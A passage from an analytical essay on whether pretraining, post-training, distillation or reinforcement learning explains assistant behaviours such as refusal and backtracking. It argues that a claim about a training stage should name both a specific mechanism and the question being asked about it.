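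The disagreement is sharper for refusal. To refuse a request for instructions for making a poison, a model has to recognize what the request is for, begin a refusal and continue it sensibly. Pretraining probably supplied most of the recognition, and a base model can often continue a refusal once someone else has written "I cannot". Post-training supplied the tendency to begin one. Minder and colleagues found chat-only features for different reasons to refuse, which suggests that post-training also added some finer distinctions. Linking a familiar category to a refusal may take little information, so the information criterion undervalues a change that users notice at once.

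A newer base model might begin the refusal without any post-training, because its pretraining text includes many conversations with assistants. Removing its post-training would remove less of the behaviour, even if both models had been post-trained identically. The same refusal in two products can therefore have different explanations, and knowing only that both went through preference optimization isn't enough to identify them.

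Backtracking is the clearest case of different stages explaining different parts of a mechanism. Ward and colleagues found a signal for it in the base model, but only the reasoning model responded to that signal by backtracking. Pretraining therefore explains why the signal was available, and distillation explains why the model responds to it. Neither explains why backtracking was common in the R1 solutions that the student copied. R1 probably backtracked often because it received more reward when it abandoned failing approaches, although its own base model may occasionally have abandoned them too.

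### Naming the mechanism and the question

These cases support a stricter version of the levels claim. Before saying that next-token prediction, or any other objective, explains something about an assistant, one should specify a mechanism and what one wants to know about it. "Why does the assistant backtrack?" is still too vague, because it could be about the signal, the response to it, or the success that made the response worth learning, and each has a different answer.

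Naming a comparison helps make the question precise, because the comparison determines which stage can be the explanation, regardless of how much compute each stage used. For example, an assistant may refuse a request that its base model would have carried out. Pretraining can't explain the difference, because both models had the same pretraining. When Qwen and Llama models were trained with the same useless rewards, the Qwen models improved greatly and the Llama models usually did not. The rewards can't explain that difference, so the answer probably lies in what the models had learned beforehand.

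Someone who wanted to credit pretraining could abuse this requirement by dividing a mechanism until every piece can be traced to the base model, then presenting the list of pieces as an explanation of the whole. If the question is why the assistant completes a proof, the connections between the pieces are part of the mechanism and also need to be explained. So evidence that a mechanism is composed of pieces from the base model shouldn't count as evidence that later training did little.

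Predicting text has shaped almost everything in the network, and defenders of "next-token predictor" may object that the requirement rules out this true and useful generalization. But the generalization applies equally to the character count, the refusal and the backtracking, so it can't explain why an assistant has one of them when its base model doesn't. The opposite slogan, that assistants are reinforcement learning models with a pretrained starting point, has the same weakness. Both slogans are more useful as reminders of where to look than as explanations.

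General claims about stages are more useful for forecasting, because nobody can name the mechanism behind an ability that doesn't exist yet. If Ord's prediction about breadth is right, models with much more reinforcement learning should improve greatly on the tasks that developers chose and much less on unrelated ones. Outsiders can test this without knowing how the network does either kind of task.
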